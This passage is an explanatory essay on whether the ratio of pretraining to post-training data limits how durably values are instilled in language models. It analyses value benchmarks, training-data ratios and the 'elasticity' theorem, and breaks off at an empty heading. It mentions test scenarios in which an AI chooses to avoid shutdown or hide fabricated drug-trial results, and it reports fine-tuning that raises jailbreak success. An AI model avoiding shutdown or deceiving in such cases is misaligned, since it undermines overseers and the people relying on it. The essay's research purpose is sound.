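# Does the ratio of pretraining to post-training data limit how deeply values can be instilled in a language model?

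## The training stages, the data ratio and what counts as deep

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous body of general text, mostly from the web, and then on a far smaller body of conversations, comparisons and graded tasks that turn it into an assistant. Most of the deliberate work on the assistant's values happens in the smaller part. Some researchers think this imbalance limits what the late training can achieve. They expect values learned after trillions of tokens of other text to form a thin layer that later training or an unusual prompt will strip off. Others think the content of the late data, its timing or the training method matters more than its relative size.

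Much of the disagreement turns on what people mean by training, by values, by depth and by the ratio itself.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The developer feeds the model text and adjusts its weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. This objective doesn't distinguish good conduct from bad, so a token in a swindler's forum post counts the same as one in a judge's ruling. The best-documented recent example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers published the data and settings for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the version with 7 billion parameters.

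Midtraining keeps the same objective but changes the data. The developer picks better or more specialised text and usually lets the learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the weights, fall towards zero. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 billion more (100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter version) to teach it to handle long documents. The result is the base model, but its training already overlaps with the assistant's, because the Olmo developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training.

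Continued pretraining is further next-token training on documents for a model that has already finished pretraining. It can use a lot of data. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which describes a model the Chinese laboratory released in December 2025, reports 943.7 billion tokens of continued pretraining to adapt an existing model to an attention mechanism that needs less compute.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The loss is still cross-entropy, but the text now consists of user messages and model answers. The loss is computed only on the answers, and the user messages serve as context. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retraced the training of the small OLMo 2 1B, lists this stage's objective as cross-entropy on assistant tokens.

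Direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually follows. Each item is a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y_c$ and a worse one $y_r$. The Olmo 3 version gives any answer $y$ a score,

$$s(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)}{|y|},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is a frozen copy from the start of the stage. The score is positive if the model has become more likely to write that answer than it was at the start. Dividing by the length $|y|$ stops long answers from dominating. Training then maximises $\log \sigma(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)])$, where $\sigma$ squashes its argument to between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective holds the model near the frozen copy. What matters is the gap between the two answers, so the model can learn from a pair even if it would never have written either.

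In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the answers itself, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from unit tests, a check on a mathematical answer, or another model that grades ordinary chat replies. The widely used group-relative method samples several answers to one prompt and credits each with its score minus the group's average, $\hat A_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)$. Olmo 3 used groups of eight.

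The order of the training stages is a convention that developers keep changing. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains separate specialists by SFT and RL, then merges them by on-policy distillation, in which one student model writes text and learns to match the specialists' probabilities at each token. The distillation step replaced the previous model's mixed RL stage.

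### Values, and four tests of their depth

The literature on this question mostly uses "value" to mean a stable disposition in choice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, which favours truthfulness, or hide them so that patients keep the drug, which favours care. The paper computes a rating for each of 16 values from many such dilemmas, much as chess players get ratings from games. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,174 scenarios with two options each. One option, such as avoiding shutdown, is misaligned but useful to an AI with almost any goal. Each question appears in eight formats, with the options in both orders, so that a preference for "answer A" is not mistaken for a preference about shutdown.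 The same questions work on a base model if the prompt tells it to answer as an AI assistant, and the resulting mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour is its alignment prior. Both papers measure only answers to written questions, and a model that picks the honest option in a questionnaire might still act differently when it has real tools.

A model can know its developer's guidelines without holding the values behind them. In the drug-trial case, it can state exactly what the guidelines require and still assign the higher probability to hiding the data. Refusing harmful requests is also different from holding those values, since a model may refuse every request for a nerve agent and have no settled disposition about fabricated trials. This matters when calculating the data ratio, because post-training safety data lean heavily towards refusal. In the fine-tuning mixture that Tice and colleagues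 used, 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations, about 7%, were safety examples. These dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous capabilities, and very few concerned what an AI should do when deception would serve its own ends.

A value is deep here if it generalizes beyond the cases in its training data and is hard to dislodge. At least four separate tests help assess this.

1. Generalisation to situations not trained on. The experimenter holds back a set of scenarios, or a whole class of them, and checks whether the model chooses in line with the value there. Tice and colleagues held back 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks and generated no training documents for them.
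2. Survival of benign fine-tuning. Someone trains the finished model on harmless material, such as chemistry problems, and measures the value again. Nobody is trying to remove anything, so a drop here is collateral damage.
3. Survival of training aimed at reversal. Here the data demonstrate the opposite value. Enough of that will presumably turn any model, so the useful result is a dose: how many examples or updates it takes, compared with a model that never had the value.
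4. Survival of changes to the prompt or the internals. The weights can stay as they are while an attacker wraps the request in role-play, appends an optimised string of characters or rephrases it persuasively. An experimenter with access to the network can also add a vector to its activations or delete some of its weights.

The second and third tests concern one part of depth, persistence through later training. The ratio argument is mainly about persistence, though people often support it with evidence from the other tests.

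The results need not agree. A value that a model learned only in chat format could survive a month of chemistry fine-tuning in that format but disappear in role-play. A broad disposition that shows up in every unseen dilemma might still be quickly removed by a few hundred examples that target it. Minder and colleagues, for example, found that adding value-related reflections only in midtraining was enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat its refusals, but brought no improvement on unseen moral dilemmas. Jailbreak benchmarks alone would have made that training look successful.

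### Three versions of the thesis

The data ratio is $R = N_{\rm pre}/N_{\rm post}$, where $N_{\rm pre}$ is the volume of pretraining data and $N_{\rm post}$ is the volume of post-training data. People who say that this ratio limits value training can mean quite different things.

The strongest claim is that the ratio $R$ sets a strict upper limit on how persistent a late-taught value can be. The limit falls as $R$ rises, and no choice of late data or training method can raise it. If this were true, most work on better post-training would be futile past a certain point. The claim is easy to refute in principle, because it would take only one value that a small dataset instils at a high ratio and that persists more than the supposed limit allows.

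A resistance claim is more modest. It holds that, other things equal, more pretraining makes a late change harder to produce or easier to undo. To test it, one could take checkpoints of a single base model at one, two and four trillion tokens, give each identical post-training, then fine-tune all of them on the same unrelated data and compare how quickly they lose the value. The claim predicts that checkpoints with more pretraining will lose it faster, but not by how much. If the effect is small, better data could well make up the difference. The best-known claim of this kind is elasticity, the claimed tendency of a fine-tuned model to revert towards its pretrained behaviour, though some of its advocates state it in terms closer to a bound.

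The weakest claim is that the amount of pretraining data has no direct effect. Pretraining still affects which values are easy to instil, because it determines which patterns of behaviour the base model already contains and how easily a little further training can bring them out. Two base models trained on different text would then need different amounts of post-training to reach the same value, even if their token counts were equal. If the text were similar, a difference in token count might matter little.

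Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to make "cheap" exact. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance when it has access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

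The program may contain a prompt, a set of small weight changes or some compressed training examples, all of which count towards its length in bits. The minimum length is uncomputable, so any working program gives only an upper bound on it. Programs of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) were enough for models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some of the tasks tested, which were school mathematics, translation and instruction following. This supports the idea that late training can work by adding little information. However, none of these tasks tests values, and the measure depends only on the score reached, regardless of whether the behaviour lasts.

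If pretraining reduces the data needed for later adaptation, then a developer with a very good base model needs less post-training data for a given result, and $R$, the ratio of pretraining to post-training data, goes up. A high ratio may therefore be a sign that the post-training was easy, rather than that it left the values shallow, as is commonly inferred.

### What the ratio is a ratio of

Tice and colleagues, for example, ran a controlled experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the base model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, counting both passes over the data.

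$$\frac{500\ \text{billion} + 50\ \text{billion}}{4\ \text{billion}} = 137.5$$

That ratio is roughly 137 to 1, or 275 to 1 if the fine-tuning data is counted once instead of twice. Neither figure includes the 270,000 preference pairs that followed, and adding their tokens would lower the ratio somewhat. Excluding prompts from the fine-tuning data would raise it. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), on a later model from the same institute, notes that its fine-tuning totals include masked tokens, such as the user's messages, on which the model receives no direct training signal.

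Counting examples gives a different ratio. Minder and colleagues pretrained on about 500 million documents and fine-tuned on 300,000 conversations, or nearly 1,700 documents per conversation. Example counts are hard to compare, however, because one example may be a two-line exchange and another a reasoning trace of many thousands of tokens. Developers also differ widely in how many examples they use. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) compares its own 338,000 fine-tuning examples with the roughly 26.6 million used for Nemotron-Cascade 2, almost 80 times as many for a model of the same size.

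The gap between pretraining and post-training is smaller when measured in gradient updates instead of tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens at about 4 million tokens per update, which gives nearly 1.5 million updates. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning used smaller batches of 1 million tokens and took about 45,000 updates. DPO added some 1,200 and RL 1,400, so the ratio of pretraining to post-training updates is about 31 to 1. But the peak learning rate was $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining, $5\times10^{-5}$ in supervised fine-tuning and $8\times10^{-8}$ in DPO, so any weighting by learning rate raises the ratio again.

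The gap between the stages is widest when measured in information. A token of text carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so a surprising token carries more information than a predictable one. A preference label carries at most one bit, though the two answers attached to it carry more. The RL run of the 7-billion-parameter Think model had 1,400 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, for a total of about 717,000 scored answers. If each score were pass or fail, the whole run would deliver at most 717,000 bits of feedback, or 90 kilobytes. Scores on a ten-point scale would raise that to about 300 kilobytes. If pretraining text carried just one bit per token, it would still supply more than 8 million times as many bits as the pass-or-fail scores. On-policy distillation of the kind used for DeepSeek-V4 narrows the gap, because the teacher supplies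 a full probability distribution over the vocabulary at every token.

The right unit for the ratio depends on the proposed mechanism. Bits or tokens suit an argument about compression, while the number and size of updates are more useful for an argument about weights drifting under later training. Compute is a fair measure of a developer's effort, but it predicts whether values persist only if effort does. A ratio without a unit, or a bound stated in tokens but defended with compute figures, doesn't settle whether the ratio limits how deeply values can be instilled.

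### Documented splits in recent models

The published token counts cluster more tightly than one might expect, so long as the comparison is with supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Model | Base-model tokens | Fine-tuning tokens | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B research model | 550 billion | about 4 billion | 137 to 1 | Tice and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 6.08 trillion | 45.4 billion | 134 to 1 | Ettinger and colleagues |
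| Olmo 3 32B Think | 5.7 trillion | 45.2 billion | 126 to 1 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, Instruct stage only | 6.08 trillion | 3.4 billion | about 1,800 to 1 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11.2 trillion | 37.5 billion (unique) | about 300 to 1 | Vergara-Browne and colleagues |

The Olmo developers trained for two epochs, but it is unclear whether the totals in their table include both. If they include only one, the Olmo ratios halve. The Instruct row shows how much the ratio depends on the kind of assistant. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, with no long reasoning trace, and its own fine-tuning stage used less than a tenth as many tokens as that of the Think models. Most of the extra tokens in the Think models are reasoning about mathematics and code, so the difference does not imply that Instruct's values are thirteen times shallower.

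The table also omits RL tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Think run could have generated at most 23.5 billion of them, because the developers capped each answer at 32,768 tokens. Adding that maximum to the denominator lowers the ratio from 134:1 to about 88:1. Pretraining datasets keep growing among the largest open models. DeepSeek-V4 had 32 trillion pretraining tokens for its smaller version and 33 trillion for the larger.

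Post-training's share of compute has grown much faster than its share of tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the context length and 5,000 for post-training, which is about 0.2% of the pretraining figure. A year later, DeepSeek reported that post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 took more than 10% as much compute as pretraining, with some 85,000 prompts for agent tasks alone. That is about a fiftyfold rise, though the two figures may not count compute in the same way.

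Outsiders can check the order of magnitude using Olmo 3. The days and GPU counts that Ettinger and colleagues report imply that the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 43,000 GPU days to train. The first RL runs lasted about five days, and the developers then continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. If RL used 224 GPUs throughout, it took about 5,800 GPU days, or 13% of the base model's total. The ratio of pretraining to post-training is therefore roughly 7 to 1 in GPU time with RL included, compared with 126 to 1 in tokens when only fine-tuning is counted.

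GPU time overstates RL's share of the computation, because chips spend much of RL generating text, which uses them less efficiently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes in its cost estimates that RL uses 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter pretraining ran at about 41%. On those numbers, RL's 13% share of GPU time would be roughly 2 to 7% of the arithmetic operations.

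The most extreme figures come from Cursor, a coding tool since renamed Grok Build. Its Composer models start from another developer's base model. Cursor confirms that Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Digital Applied reports that post-training the earlier Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* describes a launch graphic in which Cursor attributes about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to its own additional training and RL. If that figure is accurate, Cursor's training used more than five times the compute of all the training before it. Both claims are second-hand, and the 85% includes all of Cursor's additional training, not only RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*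 describes the data on RL scaling as thin. The data on compute shares also seem thin, since they consist of one lower bound from DeepSeek, one reconstruction from Olmo and these two claims about a specialised product.

These figures probably show that post-training is no longer a negligible share of compute, at least for some models. They are much weaker evidence that developers now use more compute to instill values. Cursor was training a coding agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 merged reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment into a single RL stage, so its 10% includes all three. The agent prompts came from code repositories, web searches and puzzles such as planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou. For the resistance claim, a long run of this kind could even count as a large amount of later training that earlier values would have to survive, rather than as training that instills values.

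## The compression argument that the larger dataset wins

The case for elasticity rests partly on a theorem in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats a language model as a data compressor and considers one trained on a large dataset, a small dataset and then a little further data. According to the theorem, the further data changes how well the model compresses each of the first two datasets, and the change is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If the post-training data is a hundredth the size of the pretraining data, its compression should change a hundred times as much. The paper won a Best Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and later researchers have used its theorem as a premise.

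### Prediction as compression

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. Arithmetic coding uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode a token to which the model assigns probability $p$. The average code length per token is therefore the cross-entropy loss measured in bits, so training that lowers the loss also improves compression. Ji and colleagues use this equivalence to replace the neural network with an idealised compressor that they can analyse mathematically.

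The compressor uses a token tree. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, 0 and 1, each text in a dataset is a path from the root that turns left or right at every token, and the leaf at its end has a weight equal to the text's share of the dataset. A finite model can't learn an unlimited tree, so Ji and colleagues prune it to its top $d$ layers and assume that $d$ grows with the size of the model. They apply Huffman coding to the pruned tree, which gives the shortest codes to the most common paths. The compressor splits texts longer than $d$ tokens into segments and codes each segment with the same tree.

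Several datasets share one tree. The weight of a leaf in the shared tree is the average of its weights in the separate datasets, with each dataset counted according to its size:

$$p^{D} = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

The code length for $D_i$ is then governed by $-\sum p^{D_i}\log p^{D}$, because the texts come from $D_i$ but the code is designed for the mixture. A dataset that makes up 99% of the mixture gets a code very close to its ideal one, while a dataset that makes up 1% gets a code designed mostly for other data. To put different datasets on one scale, the paper compares each compression rate with $\log M$, the code length when all $M$ leaves of the pruned tree are treated as equally likely.

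The theory also needs a distribution for the leaves' weights, and Ji and colleagues choose a Pareto distribution. Its density falls off as $x^{-(\alpha+1)}$ above some minimum $c$, so a few leaves are very heavy and most are light. They give every dataset the same $\alpha$ and $c$ and assume that a leaf's weight in one dataset is independent of its weight in the others. They name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory.

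In the theorem, $D_1$ is the large dataset (pretraining), $D_2$ is the small one (alignment training) and $D_3$ is the later disturbance. Write $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, which is much larger than 1, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, which is much smaller than 1. The version of December 2024 gives the normalised compression rates $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ of the first two datasets as related by

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

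where $\Theta$ means equality up to a constant factor. So $k$ is the data ratio.

### The spring analogy

Ji and colleagues compare this result to two springs joined end to end. Pull on the pair, and the same force $F$ runs through both, so Hooke's law gives $F = k_1\,\Delta l_1 = k_2\,\Delta l_2$. The stiff spring barely stretches and the soft one stretches a lot. In the analogy, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness. The stretch is the change in KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model and that dataset:

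$$F \propto |D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\rm KL}.$$

In this analogy, the pretraining data is the stiff spring, and the ratio would be decisive because size is the only thing in the formula that distinguishes one dataset from another. On the token counts already given for recent models, the alignment data would be about 126 to 1,800 times softer than the pretraining data. Adding more alignment data would make its spring stiffer, but improving the writing wouldn't. Ji and colleagues also compare the datasets to a metropolis and villages competing for resources, with the metropolis served first.

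In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) infer from the force formula that the pretrained distribution pulls on a model's behaviour orders of magnitude harder than the alignment data does. Tice and colleagues cite elasticity among their reasons for intervening in pretraining.

The theorem gives the rate at which compression changes under a small disturbance. It doesn't show that the model returns to its earlier state afterward, as a spring returns to its rest length when the load comes off. Two springs in series would share a stretch in the same proportions even if they never sprang back. Under the paper's separate definition of elasticity, an aligned model is elastic if some simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment training did, brings it back to within a fixed distance of the base model. That definition doesn't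 include the size of the pretraining corpus, so a model could meet it at any ratio of pretraining to post-training data, and the theorem alone doesn't show that a model meets it at a high ratio.

### A check with two outcomes

A world with only two possible texts is enough to test the theorem by hand. Let $D_1$ contain them in the proportions (0.9, 0.1) and $D_2$ in the proportions (0.1, 0.9), and let $D_1$ be 100 times larger. The joint fit is

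$$q = \frac{100\,(0.9,\,0.1) + (0.1,\,0.9)}{101} \approx (0.892,\ 0.108).$$

The model's loss on $D_2$ is $-0.1\ln 0.892 - 0.9\ln 0.108 \approx 2.015$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The lowest possible loss on $D_2$ is 0.325 nats, and a model that had never seen $D_2$ would have a loss of 2.083. Including $D_2$ in the training data closed only about 4% of the gap between these two losses.

This is already a problem for the theory as an account of assistants. A chat model that had absorbed 4% of its post-training would still mostly continue text as its base model does, and people wouldn't recognise it as an assistant.

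If we add a neutral disturbance half the size of $D_2$, with proportions (0.5, 0.5), the fit moves to about (0.890, 0.110). Loss on $D_1$ rises by about 0.0002 nats and loss on $D_2$ falls by about 0.016 nats, a ratio of 89. As the disturbance shrinks, the ratio approaches exactly 100. The change in loss is inversely related to dataset size, but loss on the smaller dataset falls.

Other disturbances give other signs:

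| Data added (half the size of $D_2$) | Change in loss on $D_1$ | Change in loss on $D_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0.5, 0.5) | +0.0002 | −0.016 |
| Like $D_1$ (0.9, 0.1) | −0.000003 | +0.0003 |
| Like $D_2$ (0.1, 0.9) | +0.0004 | −0.032 |

The joint fit gives the second text, which makes up most of $D_2$, a probability of only 0.108. Neutral data contains that text half the time, so training on it raises the probability and helps $D_2$. Only data resembling $D_1$ harms $D_2$, and the harm is tiny because the model had learned so little from $D_2$.

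The inverse relation doesn't depend on the numbers chosen or on the Pareto assumption. By definition, the joint fit minimises the total loss $kL_1 + L_2$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses per text on the two datasets. At the bottom of a valley, a short step in any direction leaves the height almost unchanged. A small disturbance therefore satisfies

$$k\,\Delta L_1 + \Delta L_2 \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta L_2 \approx -k\,\Delta L_1.$$

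When the total code length of one dataset rises, the total for the other falls by the same amount. The change per text is $k$ times larger for the smaller dataset because it has $k$ times fewer texts.

The content of the disturbance decides which one gains. If $D_3$ has the proportions $p_3$, then for a small addition

$$\frac{dL_2}{dl} = \frac{1}{k+1}\left(1 - \sum_i \frac{p_2(i)\,p_3(i)}{q(i)}\right).$$

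The small dataset gains when the sum is above 1, which happens when the disturbance contains many texts that are in $D_2$ and that the joint fit gives too little probability. In the example, the sum is about 4.23 for the neutral data and 0.93 for the data resembling $D_1$.

### The signs in the proof

The theorem in the December 2024 version conflicts with this calculation. In the theorem, the normalised rates of $D_1$ and $D_2$ both rise as the disturbance grows, so the datasets either both gain or both lose, and the valley argument rules out both possibilities.

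Part of the trouble is that the definition of the normalised rate contradicts its explanation. Equation 1 of that version sets the rate equal to $\log M - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the compressed length divided by the original length, so a larger value means better compression. According to the explanation below the equation, however, smaller values mean better compression. Readers will therefore take the theorem to mean that both datasets benefit if they follow the equation, but that both suffer if they follow the explanation.

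The proof, which Ji and colleagues give in an appendix, also loses a term. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be the weights of a leaf in the three datasets, scaled so that each averages 1. Using the equation's convention, the derivative for $D_1$ at small $l$ is the average of

$$X_1\left[\frac{X_3}{kX_1+X_2} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right].$$

The proof replaces $kX_1 + X_2$ by $kX_1$, on the grounds that $k$ is very large. That would usually be harmless. In this case, though, the fraction then averages $1/k$, and subtracting $1/(k+1)$ cancels almost all of it, leaving about $+1/k^2$. The neglected part has to be compared with that small remainder. Expanding one step further,

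$$\frac{1}{kX_1+X_2} \approx \frac{1}{kX_1} - \frac{X_2}{k^2X_1^2},$$

shows that the dropped term contributes $-\mathbb{E}[1/X_1]/k^2$, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. It is of the same order as the term the proof kept.

It is also larger, because the average of $1/X$ exceeds 1 for any quantity that averages 1 and varies at all. For the Pareto distribution this average is $\alpha^2/(\alpha^2-1)$, which is 9/8 when $\alpha = 3$. The derivative for $D_1$ is then $(1 - 9/8)/k^2 = -1/(8k^2)$, whereas the proof has a positive number. The same steps for $D_2$ give $(9/8 - 1)/k = +1/(8k)$, which agrees with the proof to leading order. The derivative for $D_2$ is therefore $-k$ times the derivative for $D_1$, as the valley argument requires. The proof gives the constant as $\alpha^2$, although its two expressions lead to $\alpha^2 - 1$. With the missing term restored, the constant is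 $-1$.

Larger values in Equation 1 mean better compression. Under the theorem's assumptions, a small disturbance unrelated to either dataset therefore makes the model compress its pretraining data slightly worse and its alignment data better. The neutral data had the same effect in the two-outcome world.

A later version of the paper changes both the definition and the theorem. The normalised rate becomes $\gamma - \log M$, so a smaller rate now does mean better compression, and the factor $k$ becomes $-k$. The rate for $D_1$ falls and the rate for $D_2$ rises. The signs are right to be opposite, but for three unrelated datasets the direction is still wrong, because under the new definition these signs mean that the alignment data is compressed less well. If Ji and colleagues had changed the signs and left the definition in Equation 1 alone, the theorem would have matched the recalculation,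 in which the alignment data is compressed better. The ACL record for the paper lists a second version beside the original but gives no reason for the revision.

Peking University's project page for the paper gives a different theorem, whose signs are right within the joint-fit model. It divides the pretraining data into three unrelated parts of equal size. The alignment data has the same distribution as one part, and the disturbance has the same distribution as another. According to the theorem, compression of the pretraining data then improves and compression of the alignment data worsens, by a factor of order $k$.

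An example with three texts confirms the direction. Suppose each part of pretraining consists of a different text 80% of the time and of each other text 10% of the time, so that pretraining as a whole contains all three equally. The alignment data consists of the second text 80% of the time, and the disturbance consists of the third text 80% of the time. With $k = 100$ and a disturbance half the size of the alignment data, loss on the alignment data rises by about 0.0024 nats, and loss on pretraining falls by far less. The sign is the same for any three unrelated parts with the same spread of weights, as long as $k$ is large.

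The repair works because the disturbance on the project page is more pretraining data of a particular kind, which the alignment data doesn't resemble. In the earlier versions, the disturbance had nothing to do with pretraining. More of this data moves the joint fit towards pretraining and away from alignment. If the disturbance resembled the alignment data instead, the signs would reverse at the same value of $k$. So within a joint fit, the ratio determines how unequally later data affects the fit to each dataset, but which fit gets worse depends on which dataset the later data resembles.

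An experiment by Bach and colleagues shows how much the content of later data can matter when the ratio stays the same. They fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 3,000 examples chosen from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. One run used the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, and another used examples with gradients near the median. Before fine-tuning, 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded against the Qwen model. That rose to 18.4% after fine-tuning on the large-gradient examples and 5.8% after fine-tuning on the median ones. For LLaMA the figures were 3.2%, 15.1% and 4.9%.

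For each model, both runs used the same pretraining corpus, the same alignment training and the same number of new examples, so the data ratio can't explain the difference between them. The large-gradient examples left the models closer to their base models. For Qwen, the KL divergence from the pretrained distribution was 0.14, compared with 0.18 after the median examples. This is consistent with reversion, which is how Bach and colleagues interpret it. But they also found that the large-gradient examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style. That mismatch in format could have caused the damage without any effect from the size of the pretraining corpus.

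### Post-training is not a joint fit

All versions of the theorem assume that the model is fitted to the union of the datasets. Ji and colleagues justify this by writing that training in stages "can be equivalently viewed as the joint compression of these datasets". This assumption seems to me a more serious weakness than the signs or the Pareto distribution, because the ratio enters the theory only through it.

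Post-training usually starts from the base model's weights and continues without the pretraining data. In the two-outcome world, a model trained on $D_1$ ends up at (0.9, 0.1), whether $D_1$ contains a thousand texts or a trillion. Suppose the model is then trained on $D_2$ alone, and its one adjustable number is the log-odds of the first text. Ten steps of gradient descent with a step size of 1 reduce its loss on $D_2$ from 2.083 to 0.355 nats, close to the minimum of 0.325. The joint fit only reached 2.015. The size of $D_1$ doesn't affect the result, because only the weights carry over, and they don't record how many texts produced them.

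Suppose someone then trains this model on neutral data alone. It moves towards (0.5, 0.5), and its loss on $D_2$ rises to 0.693. Its alignment gets worse, as it does in real benign fine-tuning, but the model stops at the neutral distribution instead of continuing to (0.9, 0.1). It has forgotten $D_2$ without reverting to $D_1$. A drop in a safety score alone wouldn't show whether a model had only forgotten $D_2$ or had reverted to $D_1$.

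The joint fit is exactly right for one kind of staged training, in which a running average estimates the frequency of the first text and the $n$th text moves the estimate $1/n$ of the way toward the new observation. Every text ends up with equal weight regardless of order, so a late dataset that makes up 1% of the texts gets 1% of the weight. If the step is instead a constant 0.01, then after 500 late texts, everything that came before has a combined weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, no matter how much of it there was.

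Language-model training follows neither rule, but developers don't keep shrinking the learning rate in proportion to the total data seen. After midtraining they raise it again for fine-tuning. For Olmo 3 they raised it to a sixth of its pretraining peak, although the fine-tuning tokens were less than 1% of the total. Developers can also make late data count for more by repeating it for several epochs. These choices change the effective weight of the data without changing $k$, which is a ratio of dataset sizes.

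Replay mixes a little earlier training data into a later stage, which makes the result closer to a joint fit of both datasets. The old data's weight is then its share of the new mixture. If a developer replays pretraining text as 5% of a fine-tuning run, that share is the same whether the original corpus had one trillion tokens or thirty trillion.

Taking the union of the datasets also leaves out the effect of context. Pretraining text and chat data rarely require the same prediction in the same context, because special tokens mark the turns of a chat. If every text in $D_2$ starts with such a marker, a model fit to both datasets can learn (0.9, 0.1) without the marker and (0.1, 0.9) with it. The loss on each dataset's original content then falls to 0.325 nats, even at a ratio of 100 to 1. Because the marker is rare in the mixture, predicting it would add a loss of $\ln 101 \approx 4.6$ nats,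 but the model never has to predict it because the developer's software inserts it.

With the marker in place, neutral data outside the chat format has no effect on the loss on $D_2$. Neutral data inside the format, at half the size of $D_2$, raises that loss by about 0.060 nats. Neither result depends on the size of $D_1$. The token tree could represent this separation, since texts with different openings take different branches. But the paper's rule for long texts codes each segment independently of earlier ones, so a marker at the start is lost after $d$ tokens. Real models can use the marker throughout a conversation, as long as it stays in their context window.

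A defender of the theory can fairly reply that real networks don't keep contexts so separate. They use the same weights for web text and chat, so training on one affects the other. A value that held only when a chat marker was present would also be shallow by some of the tests of depth. The difference in context therefore weakens the argument that the larger dataset must win inside the chat format, but it doesn't show that a value learned there will generalise.

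Pretraining volume could still affect persistence. More pretraining might leave weights that are easier to disturb, or features that fine-tuning can switch on and off more easily. The theorem can't predict whether such effects exist or how large they are, because it doesn't include weights, learning rate or order of training. The paper's comparison of models pretrained on different amounts of data therefore has to be judged as evidence separately from the theorem.

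## Whether fine-tuned models fall back to pretrained behaviour

Since post-training usually continues from the base model's weights without the pretraining data, a model with a single weight $w$ can show how quickly the late data takes effect. Suppose the new data give the loss $L(w) = \tfrac{h}{2}(w - w^*)^2$, where $w^*$ is the best weight for that data and the curvature $h$ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

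$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (1 - \eta h)(w_t - w^*),$$

so each step shrinks the distance to the new optimum by the same factor. With $\eta h = 0.01$, about 5% of the distance remains after 300 steps ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$), however many tokens came before.

In this model, pretraining length can matter only through the state in which it leaves the weights, which includes both the starting point and the curvature $h$. Whatever makes a value easy to remove would also make it easy to instil. For example, if longer pretraining doubled $h$, 300 steps would leave 0.2% of the distance instead of 5%, and a later stage pulling the other way would reverse the change just as fast.

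Real networks have billions of weights, and the curvature differs greatly between directions. Where $\eta h$ is only 0.0001, the same 300 steps leave 97% of the distance. Pretrained behaviour can survive in such directions without any force pulling the weights back, because the late data barely moves the weights along them.

### Resistance and rebound

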